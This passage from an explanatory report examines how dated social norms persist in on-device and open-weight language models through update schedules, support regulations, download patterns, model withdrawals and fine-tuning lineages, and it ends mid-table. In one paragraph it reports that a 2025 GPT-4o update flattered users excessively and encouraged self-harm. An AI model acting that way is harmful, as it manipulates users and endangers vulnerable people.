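A local model can arrive in four ways, and each leaves the decision to update it with someone different.

| How the model arrives | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| With the operating system | Apple's on-device model | When the owner installs a system version that includes a new model |
| As a separate system component | Gemini Nano on Android phones, Phi Silica on Windows computers | When the component updates itself in the background |
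| Inside an app | A model that the app's developer chose | When the developer releases a new one and the owner installs it |
| In firmware, the software built into a device's hardware | A toy with no internet connection | When the maker supplies new firmware, if the device can accept it |

Apple's on-device model changed with iOS 26.4 in early 2026 and changes again with iOS 27. Owners who stay on an earlier version keep the earlier model, so developers have to write apps that work with both. According to Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions*, developers can compare the two models directly only while the new system is in beta, before its public release. After that, they can compare the new model only with answers they recorded from the old one. App developers can't keep using a fixed version of Apple's model, as businesses can with a hosted model.

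The 26.4 release shows how a system update can change what a phone treats as acceptable. Apple announced with the release that it had improved its guardrails, the checks that block certain requests and answers, so that they would block harmless content less often. People who installed the update got a somewhat more permissive assistant. Apple described the change in one sentence and didn't specify which requests the checks had been blocking by mistake.

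Developers can also change norms without waiting for Apple. Apple suggests that they keep their prompts on a server, so that an app can fetch new instructions and save them for offline use. This updates only the norms in the prompts, not those trained into the model.

On Android, a system service called AICore manages Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, and "keeps the model up-to-date" (Google, *Gemini Nano*). Google says AICore installs new versions in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days so the phone can switch back if something goes wrong.

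But not every phone gets the newest model. A July 2026 version of Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists the Pixel 9 with the second generation of Gemini Nano, almost a year after the third had launched on the Pixel 10, though Google may have improved the second generation in the meantime. A newer phone doesn't always have a newer model either. The same list shows OPPO's Find X8 with the third generation and the Xiaomi 17, which came out about a year later, with the second.

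The differences between devices are likely to increase. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes a fast version and a more capable version of the next generation, which Google built on two sizes of Gemma 4. Apple used to provide the same on-device model on all its devices. In *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a 2026 Apple developer forum thread, an Apple designer confirmed that the most powerful devices would now run one model and all the others a smaller one. Two people with fully updated iPhones may therefore get different advice on the same question.

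Microsoft delivers its small model, Phi Silica, to certain Windows 11 computers through Windows Update. According to Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), the notice for an August 2026 version, the model installs automatically but requires the latest general update to Windows. A computer that is behind on Windows updates therefore misses new models too.

Microsoft released new versions of Phi Silica in April, May and June 2025. Frequent updates don't necessarily bring newer norms, because a new version may only make the same model faster or fix a fault. The August 2026 notice describes the update only as a new release, so an owner can't tell from it whether Microsoft retrained the model on newer text.

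Developers who want more control can put their own model inside an app, and Apple supports this. Doing so affects norms much as pinning a hosted model does, except that no provider can retire the copy. If the developer abandons the app, the model stays on the phone of everyone who keeps it installed.

### What happens to add-on adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for a particular purpose and attaches to a model without changing the model's own weights. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends adapters for several purposes, including making the model follow a specific style or policy. A company could use one to make the phone's model follow the company's rules for dealing with customers.

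An Apple adapter works only with the model version the developer trained it for, so a developer whose customers have different system versions has to train one for each. Apple estimates that training an adapter for a complex task takes at least 5,000 sample answers. Its training software doesn't work with iOS 27, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum, confirms that Apple no longer supports adapters from that version on.

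Suppose the hypothetical bank from earlier sections trained an adapter for iOS 26 on the forms of address its customers preferred in 2025. Customers who move to iOS 27 lose the adapter, and the bank has to put its rules into a prompt or supply its own model. Customers who stay on iOS 26 can keep the adapter, which still uses the 2025 forms of address.

Microsoft has no such strict rule for Phi Silica. It advises developers to watch for changes in the model's behaviour, including after Windows updates, and to retrain or update their adapters if they detect any. This relies on developers noticing a change, and an adapter whose norms are out of date might behave just as it did before.

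Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* warns that a model can pick up outdated information and stereotypes from the data used to train an adapter, and gives sexist language as an example. The warning is about bias learned during training, not norms that go out of date afterward.

Google trains some adapters itself. According to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025), Google tests each feature, such as proofreading, in every supported language, using other language models, statistical measures and human raters. Based on the results, Google adds an adapter where needed so that the feature meets the same standard on every version of Gemini Nano.

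This consistency helps app developers, but like the regression tests described earlier, it could also hold back new norms. If Google kept judging a rewriting feature by what raters considered polite in 2024, an adapter might make a newer model keep writing that way. Chang and colleagues don't discuss how often Google renews its test material, so this is only a possibility.

### Do updates last as long as the device?

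Software updates probably last as long as a typical phone does. The European Commission's *Smartphones and Tablets* puts the average lifetime of a mid-range smartphone at 3.0 years and projects that new EU rules will raise it to 4.1. Some manufacturers promise updates for much longer. Google offers seven years of them for the Pixel 9, according to Bonggolto's *Google is making Gemini Nano available for all Android apps*. It is harder for updates to last as long as a car. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and most cars are older than that when their owners scrap them.

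But software support doesn't guarantee a new model. The Pixel 9 went on sale in August 2024, so seven years of updates would end in August 2031. Suppose its first model had a training cutoff of August 2023. The table compares two phones. One gets a new model every August until support ends, each with a cutoff one year before its release. The other gets all its other updates but keeps its first model.

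| Date | Age of the phone | Pretraining norms if the model is replaced every year | Pretraining norms if the first model stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 4 years | 1 year old | 5 years old |
| August 2031 | 7 years | 1 year old | 8 years old |
| August 2034 | 10 years | 4 years old | 11 years old |

In August 2028, both phones have full software support, but the norms in one are four years older than those in the other. The real schedule for most phones presumably lies between these extremes. For comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's pretraining norms were about five years old when it was retired.

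The norms in a car's local assistant could get much older than that. If a carmaker followed the same yearly schedule from August 2024 but stopped after five years, the last model would have a cutoff of August 2028. An owner still driving the car in August 2039 would have an assistant with norms that were eleven years old, or sixteen if the carmaker had never replaced the first model. These figures are the age of the norms and don't measure how much norms would have changed in that time.

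### What the rules on support periods require

The EU's ecodesign rules, which aim to reduce waste by making products last longer, set how long phones must be supported. According to European Commission guidance, manufacturers of smartphones and tablets placed on the EU market from 20 June 2025 must make operating system upgrades available for at least five years after they place the last unit of a model on the market. A phone that stays on sale for two years should therefore have updates available for at least seven years after its launch.

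The legal text of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of update:

- Security updates mainly make the device more secure.
- Corrective updates fix bugs, errors or malfunctions.
- Functionality updates mainly add new functions.

These rules probably cover a built-in model, because the regulation counts pre-installed apps that the user can't remove as part of the operating system. But an update that changed only the model's outdated norms would fit none of the three definitions well. It wouldn't close a security hole or add a function. A regulator could call an outdated norm an error, but the definition seems to cover only software that doesn't work as its maker intended.

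An introductory paragraph of the regulation also lets manufacturers either move a phone to the latest version of the operating system or keep updating the version it had when sales ended. If the model comes with the operating system, a manufacturer that chose the second option could comply for five years without replacing the model.

The same rules require spare parts for seven years after sales end, two years longer than the minimum for updates. An owner could have an old phone repaired with new parts after its model has stopped changing. If the rules lengthen the average phone's life by 1.1 years, as expected, a model that the manufacturer never replaces will also stay in use 1.1 years longer on average.

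The European Commission must review the regulation by September 2027 and consider longer update periods and the rules on functionality updates. The regulation's most recent amendment, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2006* (2025), changed the details on spare parts and the range of products covered but not the update periods.

Other laws on connected products focus on security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, will require makers of most products with digital elements to deal with security weaknesses for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. The act excludes cars, which have their own EU rules. Since April 2024, the UK's product security regime has required makers of consumer connected products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but it doesn't set a minimum length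 for that period.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined the web pages of 184 connected products in 2024 and found that about 89% did not disclose how long the maker would provide software updates. A buyer who does find the date when updates will end still doesn't learn from it when the maker trained the model or whether the updates will include a new one.

None of these support rules requires a manufacturer to keep a model's norms current. They can help indirectly, because a manufacturer that still sends security fixes to a device can send a new model the same way. Whether it does so is a commercial decision, and an older device may lack the memory or processing power for the newer model.

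### Devices that updates do not reach

A model that runs offline usually still needs an internet connection to be updated. Someone who keeps a phone offline for two years can keep using its model but will miss every update released in that time.

Some organisations keep computers air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, usually because a break-in would do serious damage, as it would at a power station. Staff can still install a new model from a storage drive, but each transfer could also bring in malicious software, and they would have to test the model before relying on it, so an operator might reasonably put off updating for years. The risk from outdated norms is probably small if the model only looks up instructions in maintenance manuals. It would be greater if supervisors also used the model to draft staff appraisals, which depend on current ideas of fair treatment.

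A cheap toy with a model fixed in its firmware might have no way to receive a new one. Its maker could change the model in the next batch, but toys already sold would keep the old one until they broke or somebody threw them away. Families also pass toys on, so a second or third child could be talking to one many years after the maker chose its model. An adult can tell when a toy's remark about what girls are good at is old-fashioned, but a four-year-old may not be able to.

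## How long do old downloadable models stay in use, and can they be withdrawn?

A toy with no internet connection keeps its first model because nobody can send it a new one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can replace it at any time, but nobody else can do it for them, and they have no retirement date to meet. How old the norms in these models get therefore depends on how long people choose to keep them.

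Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models for others to download. It keeps records of downloads, comments and which existing models developers used to build new ones. Some studies of these records suggest that people lose interest in a model within weeks, while others show heavy demand for models that are several years old. These studies cover how long models stay in use, not their norms. Many of the models also don't write text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models and found that text generators accounted for only about 20% of downloads among the most popular models in 2025. Others convert text into numbers for search, transcribe speech or make images.

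### Signs of rapid turnover

Discussion of a new model usually dies down quickly. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the comments and proposed changes on the pages of 1.1 million models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Groups with a shared interest, such as running models on Apple computers, tended to move together from one release to the next.

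But comments are a poor measure of use. Many came from people who had trouble getting a model to run, and once they solved the problem they could use it for years without commenting again. The study gives better evidence that developers rarely update a model's weights after release. Choksi and colleagues explain that developers have little reason to, since they can use the same computing power for a better model. Anyone who wants newer norms will usually have to switch to a different model.

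Download rankings change quickly too. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the thousand most downloaded models at four dates between 2022 and April 2024 in *What do we know about Hugging Face?* About half the list changed each time. In total, 2,535 models appeared on it, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent list for NPM, a long-established library of JavaScript code. But some models dropped out and later returned, and a model can leave the top thousand without losing users if others grow faster. The study is also more than two years old, and Hugging Face has grown a lot since.

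People who use open-weight models through a hosted service seem to switch fastest. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many developers, so switching can be as simple as changing a name. Lambert and Brand (2026) used its figures in *The ATOM Report* to see which open models people were using. Meta's models, chiefly the Llama family, processed 37.4% of the tokens in January 2025 and none by August. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 had a 27.2% share by January 2026.

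The fall to zero does not show that people stopped using Llama models, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month. A Llama model in eleventh place would have counted as zero. Longpre and colleagues did not rely on OpenRouter because they considered its range of models and users too limited and thought its figures favoured models that customers could not easily reach elsewhere.

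### Signs of persistence

Llama appears to be doing much better when measured by downloads. By Lambert and Brand's count, total downloads of Llama models rose 47% in six months, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, though Meta released few models in that period. Some of the increase may be automated traffic, since the researchers removed unusual spikes from their earlier data but not from the data they collected after July 2025.

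Developers also continue to build on Llama. In August 2024, at its peak, it was the starting point for 44% of the new fine-tuned models and other adaptations that Lambert and Brand tracked. Its share then fell, but held at about 10% from May 2025 to March 2026. These figures depend on developers naming the original model. They also include any adaptation with more than five downloads, so they measure what people make more than what people use. An adaptation made in 2026 from a 2024 model also looks new on the website, although its pretraining is older.

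Running download totals are easy to misread because they never fall, so an old model can stay high on the list long after people stop downloading it. In May 2026, the most downloaded language model with 7 to 9 billion weights was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in July 2024, with 152.4 million total downloads. A version of Llama 2, released in 2023, had 31.2 million.

Downloads in a given period are a better guide, and here too Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number for models from before 2023. They attribute these downloads to outdated software that keeps loading a model without making any real use of it, rather than to popularity. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test their code, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The example shows that such downloads happen,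 but not how many of the old models' downloads they explain.

To remove this traffic, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This filter suits their purpose of seeing which developers and countries were gaining influence, but the filtered data can't show how long people keep using old models. If a company downloads a two-year-old model today and builds a customer service system on it, the filter discards that download along with the automatic ones. Longpre and colleagues themselves suggest that more than a year may pass between a model's development and its deployment, because developers are making larger models faster than most users can adopt them.

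### Copies that nobody can count

Even perfect download records would miss much of a model's use. Suppose a developer releases a language model in January 2024, and three people or organisations are involved with it in 2026.

| What happens in 2026 | People using the model | Downloads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital runs a copy that it saved in 2024 | 2,000 | 0 |
| A software company's automatic tests fetch the model once a day | 0 | 365 |
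| A student tries the model once | 1 | 1 |

The unfiltered total is 366 downloads, all but one automatic. The one-year filter reduces the total to zero. Neither figure reflects the 2,000 people at the hospital.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that download counts can understate use. A large private installation may count as one download, cloud companies may serve many customers from their own stored copy, and people can get models from other websites, such as ModelScope. The researchers still found that downloads correlate strongly with the other available measures of use. That is a good reason to trust downloads for comparing model families, but it doesn't show how long anyone keeps a copy.

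Developers can't see private copies being used because a model is just a set of files. The owner needs a suitable program and a computer with enough memory to run it, but no account or connection to the developer. The provider of a hosted model receives every request, so it knows exactly how many customers still depend on an old version, while the developer of a downloaded model may see one download, or none if the owner got the files from a colleague. About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of which are small enough to run on a good home computer.

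Researchers can examine servers left open to the internet, as *Ollama in the Wild* did, but the ages cited earlier from that study are those of the server software, not the models. Organisations that keep their servers behind a firewall may be better at updating software, or more reluctant to change a system that works.

The signs of turnover and persistence are compatible. People choosing a model today mostly choose a recent one, which is enough to produce rapid changes in comments, rankings and OpenRouter's figures. People who chose a model two years ago may still be using it because they have had no reason to switch. Nobody can count these users, so the typical lifetime of an installed open-weight model is unknown.

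### Why a release cannot be reversed

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, calls open-weight releases "irreversible". The developer can ask websites to remove the model, but every copy already downloaded keeps working.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to show why open-weight models are hard to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ran the model itself, so restoring an earlier version solved the problem for everyone. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Filters don't give the developer lasting control either, since whoever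 runs the model can switch them off.

Safety researchers worry that a release can't be undone mainly because someone could deliberately misuse the model, for example by removing its safeguards to help with a crime. The usual remedy is caution before release. Bengio and colleagues want developers to test what people could do with a model after modifying it, and Casper and colleagues discuss giving people limited access first so developers can look for unexpected uses.

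These precautions would do little about ageing norms, because testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities it already has but not which of its currently acceptable norms will be out of date in five years. Developers could at least publish the training cutoff and say when they expect people to review or replace the model.

Outdated norms may be easier to deal with than misuse in one respect. A criminal who wants a particular model will look for a copy, but most people with an outdated model are probably not attached to its norms. They have a system that works and no reminder to change it. Casper and colleagues accept that a model can become much less accessible when its developer stops offering it, even though existing copies remain. A notice on the download page might therefore persuade many new users to choose another model, but it would not reach existing users, such as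 a hospital that saved its copy in 2024.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the spread of released weights as irreversible and recommends research on tools that trace harmful models back to their origin. A customer or regulator could also use such tools to identify the model behind a chatbot, then look up its training cutoff and estimate how old its norms are.

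Being unable to withdraw released models also has advantages. Old checkpoints stay available for the direct test of ageing norms described earlier, and a developer can't impose its current views on everyone who uses its older models.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written descriptions, shows what happens when a publisher tries to withdraw an open-weight model. The AI company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. An image generator has norms in a looser sense than a chatbot, for example in whom it draws when asked for a nurse or a company director, and in what it will draw at all.

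The first attempt to remove the model failed. Someone requested a takedown in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. Hugging Face staff did not know what Runway and Stability AI had agreed about ownership, so they marked the page as possibly disputed and waited for a formal legal request. The model was still available in August 2024.

By then there was a much more serious reason to remove it. Researchers had found child abuse images in LAION, a collection used to train image generators. Stanford researcher David Thiel, who wrote the report on those images, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such material. Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit pictures. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face in late August, according to ABC News' *Child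 abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it had not actively maintained.

By 7 September 2024, soon after the withdrawal, a group calling itself the SD v1.5 community had put a copy of the model back on Hugging Face. The group described its subject as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". In November 2025, the copy's page showed 2.36 million downloads, probably for the previous 30 days, since that is the period Hugging Face reports.

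Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also appear in the download study by Longpre and colleagues, which lists the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One copy is second with 2.4% of downloads, and an "archive" copy is fifth with 1.1%. Together they account for 3.5%, more than the 2.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the model at the top of the list. The one-year filter was meant to exclude old models, and this 2022 model passed it only because each new upload has a new creation date.

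The withdrawal probably also distorted the earlier records. The study includes only models that were public when the researchers collected their data, so any downloads from Runway's deleted page should be missing. A reader who doesn't know this history could conclude that a popular new model appeared in late 2024.

These downloads don't prove that millions of people were making pictures with the model, because many image-generation programs request it by name and some of the traffic could, like vLLM's tests, involve no real use. But some people certainly wanted it. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help because the original page was gone and they needed the model for further training. The reply directed them to another page "with the same content".

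The advice shows how withdrawing a downloadable model differs from retiring a hosted one. When Runway removed its page, users only had to point their programs to another address for the same weights. That change takes a moment, and the output stays exactly the same.

Copies have since multiplied. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a copy of the archive version, whose description warns that the model is "several major generational upgrades behind". flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another page as a mirror of the deprecated original. That page was still online in August 2026, when the training material was more than three and a half years old. Such warnings help people who read them before choosing a model, but they have no effect on programs that download the files automatically.

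Hugging Face could have done more to stop the copying. A website can recognise an exact duplicate of a file, though slightly altered versions are harder to catch. But when one site removes a model, users may just move it to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved models of real people to Hugging Face from Civitai, another sharing site, which had deleted at least 50,000 such models. Some users had shared software for transferring them in batches.

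Concern about child abuse images was not enough to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 from circulation, so a developer who wants to withdraw a model because its norms are out of date can expect even less cooperation. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unusually popular, and people had built many tools around it. An obscure model might disappear from public websites when its publisher removed it, although private copies would survive.

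### A licence clause about the latest version

Runway released the model under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, as the label on its original page shows in *Update README.md* (2023). One clause asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The clause makes whoever holds a copy responsible for keeping it current, unlike a retirement date or a software update.

It is unclear whether anyone has ever enforced the clause, and enforcement would be difficult because a publisher can't sue over private copies it doesn't know about. The publisher would also have little to gain, since a user who keeps an old model for their own purposes costs it nothing.

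The wording is also hard to apply. After Runway withdrew version 1.5, a user who wanted to comply would have had to work out whether a later Stable Diffusion model from another company counted as the latest version. The phrase "reasonable efforts" also leaves room for users to keep the old model. A newer one may need a more powerful computer, or may not work with add-ons that an artist has spent months training, and many people would consider these good reasons not to switch.

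Such a clause also depends on people knowing that the licence exists. According to Longpre and colleagues, 31% of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence, up from 17% in 2022 and earlier. Even strict conditions are easy to avoid. Meta requires people to accept its terms and provide personal information to get Llama 3 from its official page, but in the discussions that Choksi and colleagues read, users who had trouble getting access told one another where to find copies uploaded by others. The researchers warn that licence restrictions can protect publishers from liability without doing much about the harm.

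A business might still take the clause seriously, since its lawyers are more likely than a hobbyist to read the licence. But the clause would conflict with the business's reasons for pinning a version, and requiring an immediate switch, with no time for testing, might make its service less safe.

Following the clause wouldn't guarantee newer norms either, because a new version could have been trained on the same old material, like some updates to on-device models.

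## Do fine-tuned versions inherit the dated norms of the original?

Someone who replaces an old open-weight model with one uploaded last week may get many of the same norms back, because the newer model may have been built from the old one instead of trained from scratch. The date on the download page is only the date of the latest upload, which can come years after the original developer stopped gathering training text.

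Hugging Face's records show fairly well which models descend from which. Careful experiments have also tested whether values pass from one model to the next, but hardly any varied the age of the original model, so the evidence about outdated norms is mostly indirect.

### How people make descendants

| Method | What the developer does | Can it bring in newer norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the model's weights on new examples | Yes, if the examples are recent and bear on norms |
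| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights alone | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them | No newer than the newest parent's |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model needs less memory | No |
| Distillation | Trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher | Only if the teacher's norms are newer |

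Merging and quantisation may change some answers, but they use no training text, so the resulting model's norms still date from when its parent models were trained. Fine-tuning does use new text, but fine-tuning a 2023 model on last month's invoices mainly makes it better at processing invoices rather than updating its norms.

Distillation can carry norms between unrelated models. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to favour one group's opinions, then used them as teachers for three smaller models, one each from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The students acquired the teachers' preferences even when the training material contained no explicit questions of opinion. A developer who distils an old model for its skill at summarising could unintentionally pass on its norms.

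### Family trees of published models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the tags that link a model to its parent. They counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains of three generations, where a fine-tuned model was itself fine-tuned, and 10,965 chains of four. Some trees, which include other kinds of descendant, run to nearly 40 generations.

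IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had a small family of 147 members in five generations. The original had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. The family trees leave out any relationship the uploader did not record, so the real families are larger.

Some information is lost between a model and its descendants. On average, a parent's model card, the document describing a model and its training, was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of descendants had cards containing wording such as "automatically generated". About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence was among those that tended to be replaced, so its request to use the latest version can disappear too.

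Descendants also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. If the fine-tuning examples are also in English, any norms they bring probably suit English speakers better than the original model's other users. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, but this isn't evidence about norms because the comparison covered the models' descriptions, not their answers.

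The listed upload date can be wrong even for an original model. Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already on the site. A model uploaded in 2019 therefore appears to be about three years younger than it is.

### Few publishers return to their models

A publisher could keep a fine-tuned version current by training it again, but most publishers do little after the first upload. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) examined the recorded changes to more than 380,000 models in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*. The median model had three changes and one author, and 71% had fewer than five changes. The median interval between changes was 27 minutes, which suggests that many publishers upload a model in one sitting and then leave it.

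The researchers sorted the models into two groups by how much maintenance they received, and 83.5% fell into the low-maintenance group. This percentage partly reflects the method, which had to produce exactly two groups. The high-maintenance group is also hard to interpret, because some training programs automatically save a new version at every step, and many other changes only edited the models' documentation. The data date from November 2023.

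The study itself used a model with a hidden lineage. To classify the changes, Castaño and colleagues fine-tuned a model that another team had already fine-tuned from DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT. BERT's training text ran to 2018, so a tool made for a 2023 study was built on text at least five years old. This hardly matters for sorting notes about software, but it could matter more for a chatbot built the same way.

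### Can fine-tuning make up for old pretraining?

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of age in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained four models on text ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 respectively, then fine-tuned each one on five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers. Each task had training and test material sorted by year, so the researchers could vary the age of the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples separately.

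A one-year gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores by 2.84 points on average, and a one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test lowered them by 0.41. Old pretraining text lowered scores even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test. If the loss grows in proportion to the gap, a five-year gap for the pretraining text would lower scores by about 2 points, less than a one-year gap for the fine-tuning examples.

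These tasks measured skill rather than norms, so the experiment supports the idea that traces of the base model's period survive fine-tuning, but it can't show how much of an outdated attitude would survive. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion weights. Old pretraining text had almost no measurable effect on a much smaller version with 20 million weights, so the effect may be larger in today's larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish that trend.

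Earlier work on social bias reached conflicting conclusions. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that developers could reduce bias once in a parent model and keep the benefit after others fine-tuned it. Its tasks included detecting hate speech and guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

Two years later, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in the parent might not improve the fine-tuned model's behaviour. They thought developers would do better to choose the fine-tuning data carefully. But they also found that a pretrained model could still pass on prejudices. Changing how often words such as "she" and "surgeon" appeared together in the fine-tuning data did not work on a pretrained model. The two studies leave open how much of a parent's bias a developer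 can expect to remove.

### Newer evidence that fine-tuning sets values

Chatbot research since 2025 suggests a larger role for later training. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues described in the first section, fine-tuning on WildChat made a small Llama model much more neutral about immigration. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers from 2023, left its neutrality almost unchanged and raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 percentage points.

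The datasets had these leanings. On the tested topics, 72.3% of the WildChat entries were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca entries were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they may replace its inherited stances without meaning to.

Preference optimisation had little effect in those experiments, partly because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually express similar values and differ in tone, length or style. Bhatia and colleagues also wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With these pairs, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises a model for departing from its starting point, preserved the model's earlier stances. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model, strengthened stances that the model already favoured but moved it only partway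 towards opposing ones.

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the situation of a fine-tuned model. They made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic on questions that divided the two parties. They then trained each version again on different mixtures of the two parties' opinions.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning overcame the inherited leaning in every version, and the models became balanced when the new material represented the two sides roughly equally. DPO with balanced material left the models close to where they had started, so a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to become balanced. In some sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, no mixture restored balance.

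Fine-tuning succeeded with material that covered the same questions as the test, with 25 rewordings of each, and few people who fine-tune a model for customer service would cover its norms so thoroughly. Because post-training can exaggerate an imbalance, as noted earlier, a model may also express a newer norm almost every time when only 70% of the examples reflect it, which would bias a stale model in the other direction.

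Training on some questions also shifted answers to others, though by less. The earlier bank example treated each norm separately, so new examples about forms of address had no effect on advice to fathers. In real training, changing one norm probably has some effect on others. But opinions that divide political parties tend to go together, so a model can infer one from another more easily than it could infer a view of parental leave from a rule about titles.

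### Newer evidence that the base model persists

Other evidence suggests the base model has more influence. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment described earlier, the effects of different pretraining texts persisted after identical post-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found something similar in reward models, which score answers during some kinds of preference optimisation. Developers train these models on human preferences but build them from existing language models.

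Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built from Google's Gemma and others from Llama. They asked questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible one-word answer. Models built from Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built from Llama did so for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data, yet the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

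The researchers found the same difference in the original pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models on identical data from two separate collections, in varying amounts, and the difference proved "surprisingly durable". The comparison was between two companies' models rather than older and newer ones, and preferring one word to another is very different from advising someone on how to treat a colleague. Still, the result shows that later training on human preferences doesn't erase everything a model learned in pretraining.

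It also means that a model can be influenced by an older model it isn't descended from in the usual sense. Suppose a developer pretrains a new model on recent text and scores its answers with a reward model built from a 2023 model. People wouldn't normally call the new model a descendant of the 2023 one, but the older model's preferences could still influence which answers it learns to give.

### Which date matters more?

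Two simple hypotheses are that a fine-tuned model's norms date from the training of its base model or from its most recent post-training. Under the first, every version of a 2023 model keeps the norms of 2023 or earlier, however recently somebody fine-tuned it. Under the second, an organisation could keep an old model's norms current by fine-tuning it now and then, which costs far less than pretraining.

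For subjects that the fine-tuning examples cover well, the evidence favours dating a model's norms to its post-training. Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. both found that supervised fine-tuning could largely determine a model's stance on a question. For subjects that the examples barely touch, it is safer to assume the norms date from the base model, since pretraining left traces in every experiment that varied it. Most specialised descendants probably keep many of these older norms, because their makers were trying to improve a skill rather than update the model's norms.

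A norm learned in fine-tuning may also be less stable than an inherited one. In the intervention tests by Liu and colleagues described in the first section, answers flipped more often in models whose later training had reversed an earlier leaning. A fine-tuned model that has learned to ask customers how they want to be addressed might go back to guessing more easily than a model that learned to ask from the start. Those tests covered partisan opinions, so this is only a plausible extension.

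Nobody appears to have directly compared the effects of the pretraining and post-training dates. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training and left the influence of pretraining for future work. To combine the existing designs, a researcher could pretrain several models on text with different end dates, as Longpre and colleagues did, give them all the same post-training, and ask them questions from an opinion survey. Any difference between the models' answers would then come from the age of the pretraining text.

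### A lineage of three generations

Bhatia and colleagues, for example, made one of their models by fine-tuning a Llama 3 base model on WildChat and then training the result on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. Suppose somebody uploads the final model to Hugging Face on 1 January 2027. The table gives the minimum age of each layer of training data on that date, assuming the data was gathered as late as the year the base model or dataset appeared.

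| Generation | Training material | Latest possible date | Minimum age on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Llama 3 base model | Meta's pretraining text | 2024 | 2 years |
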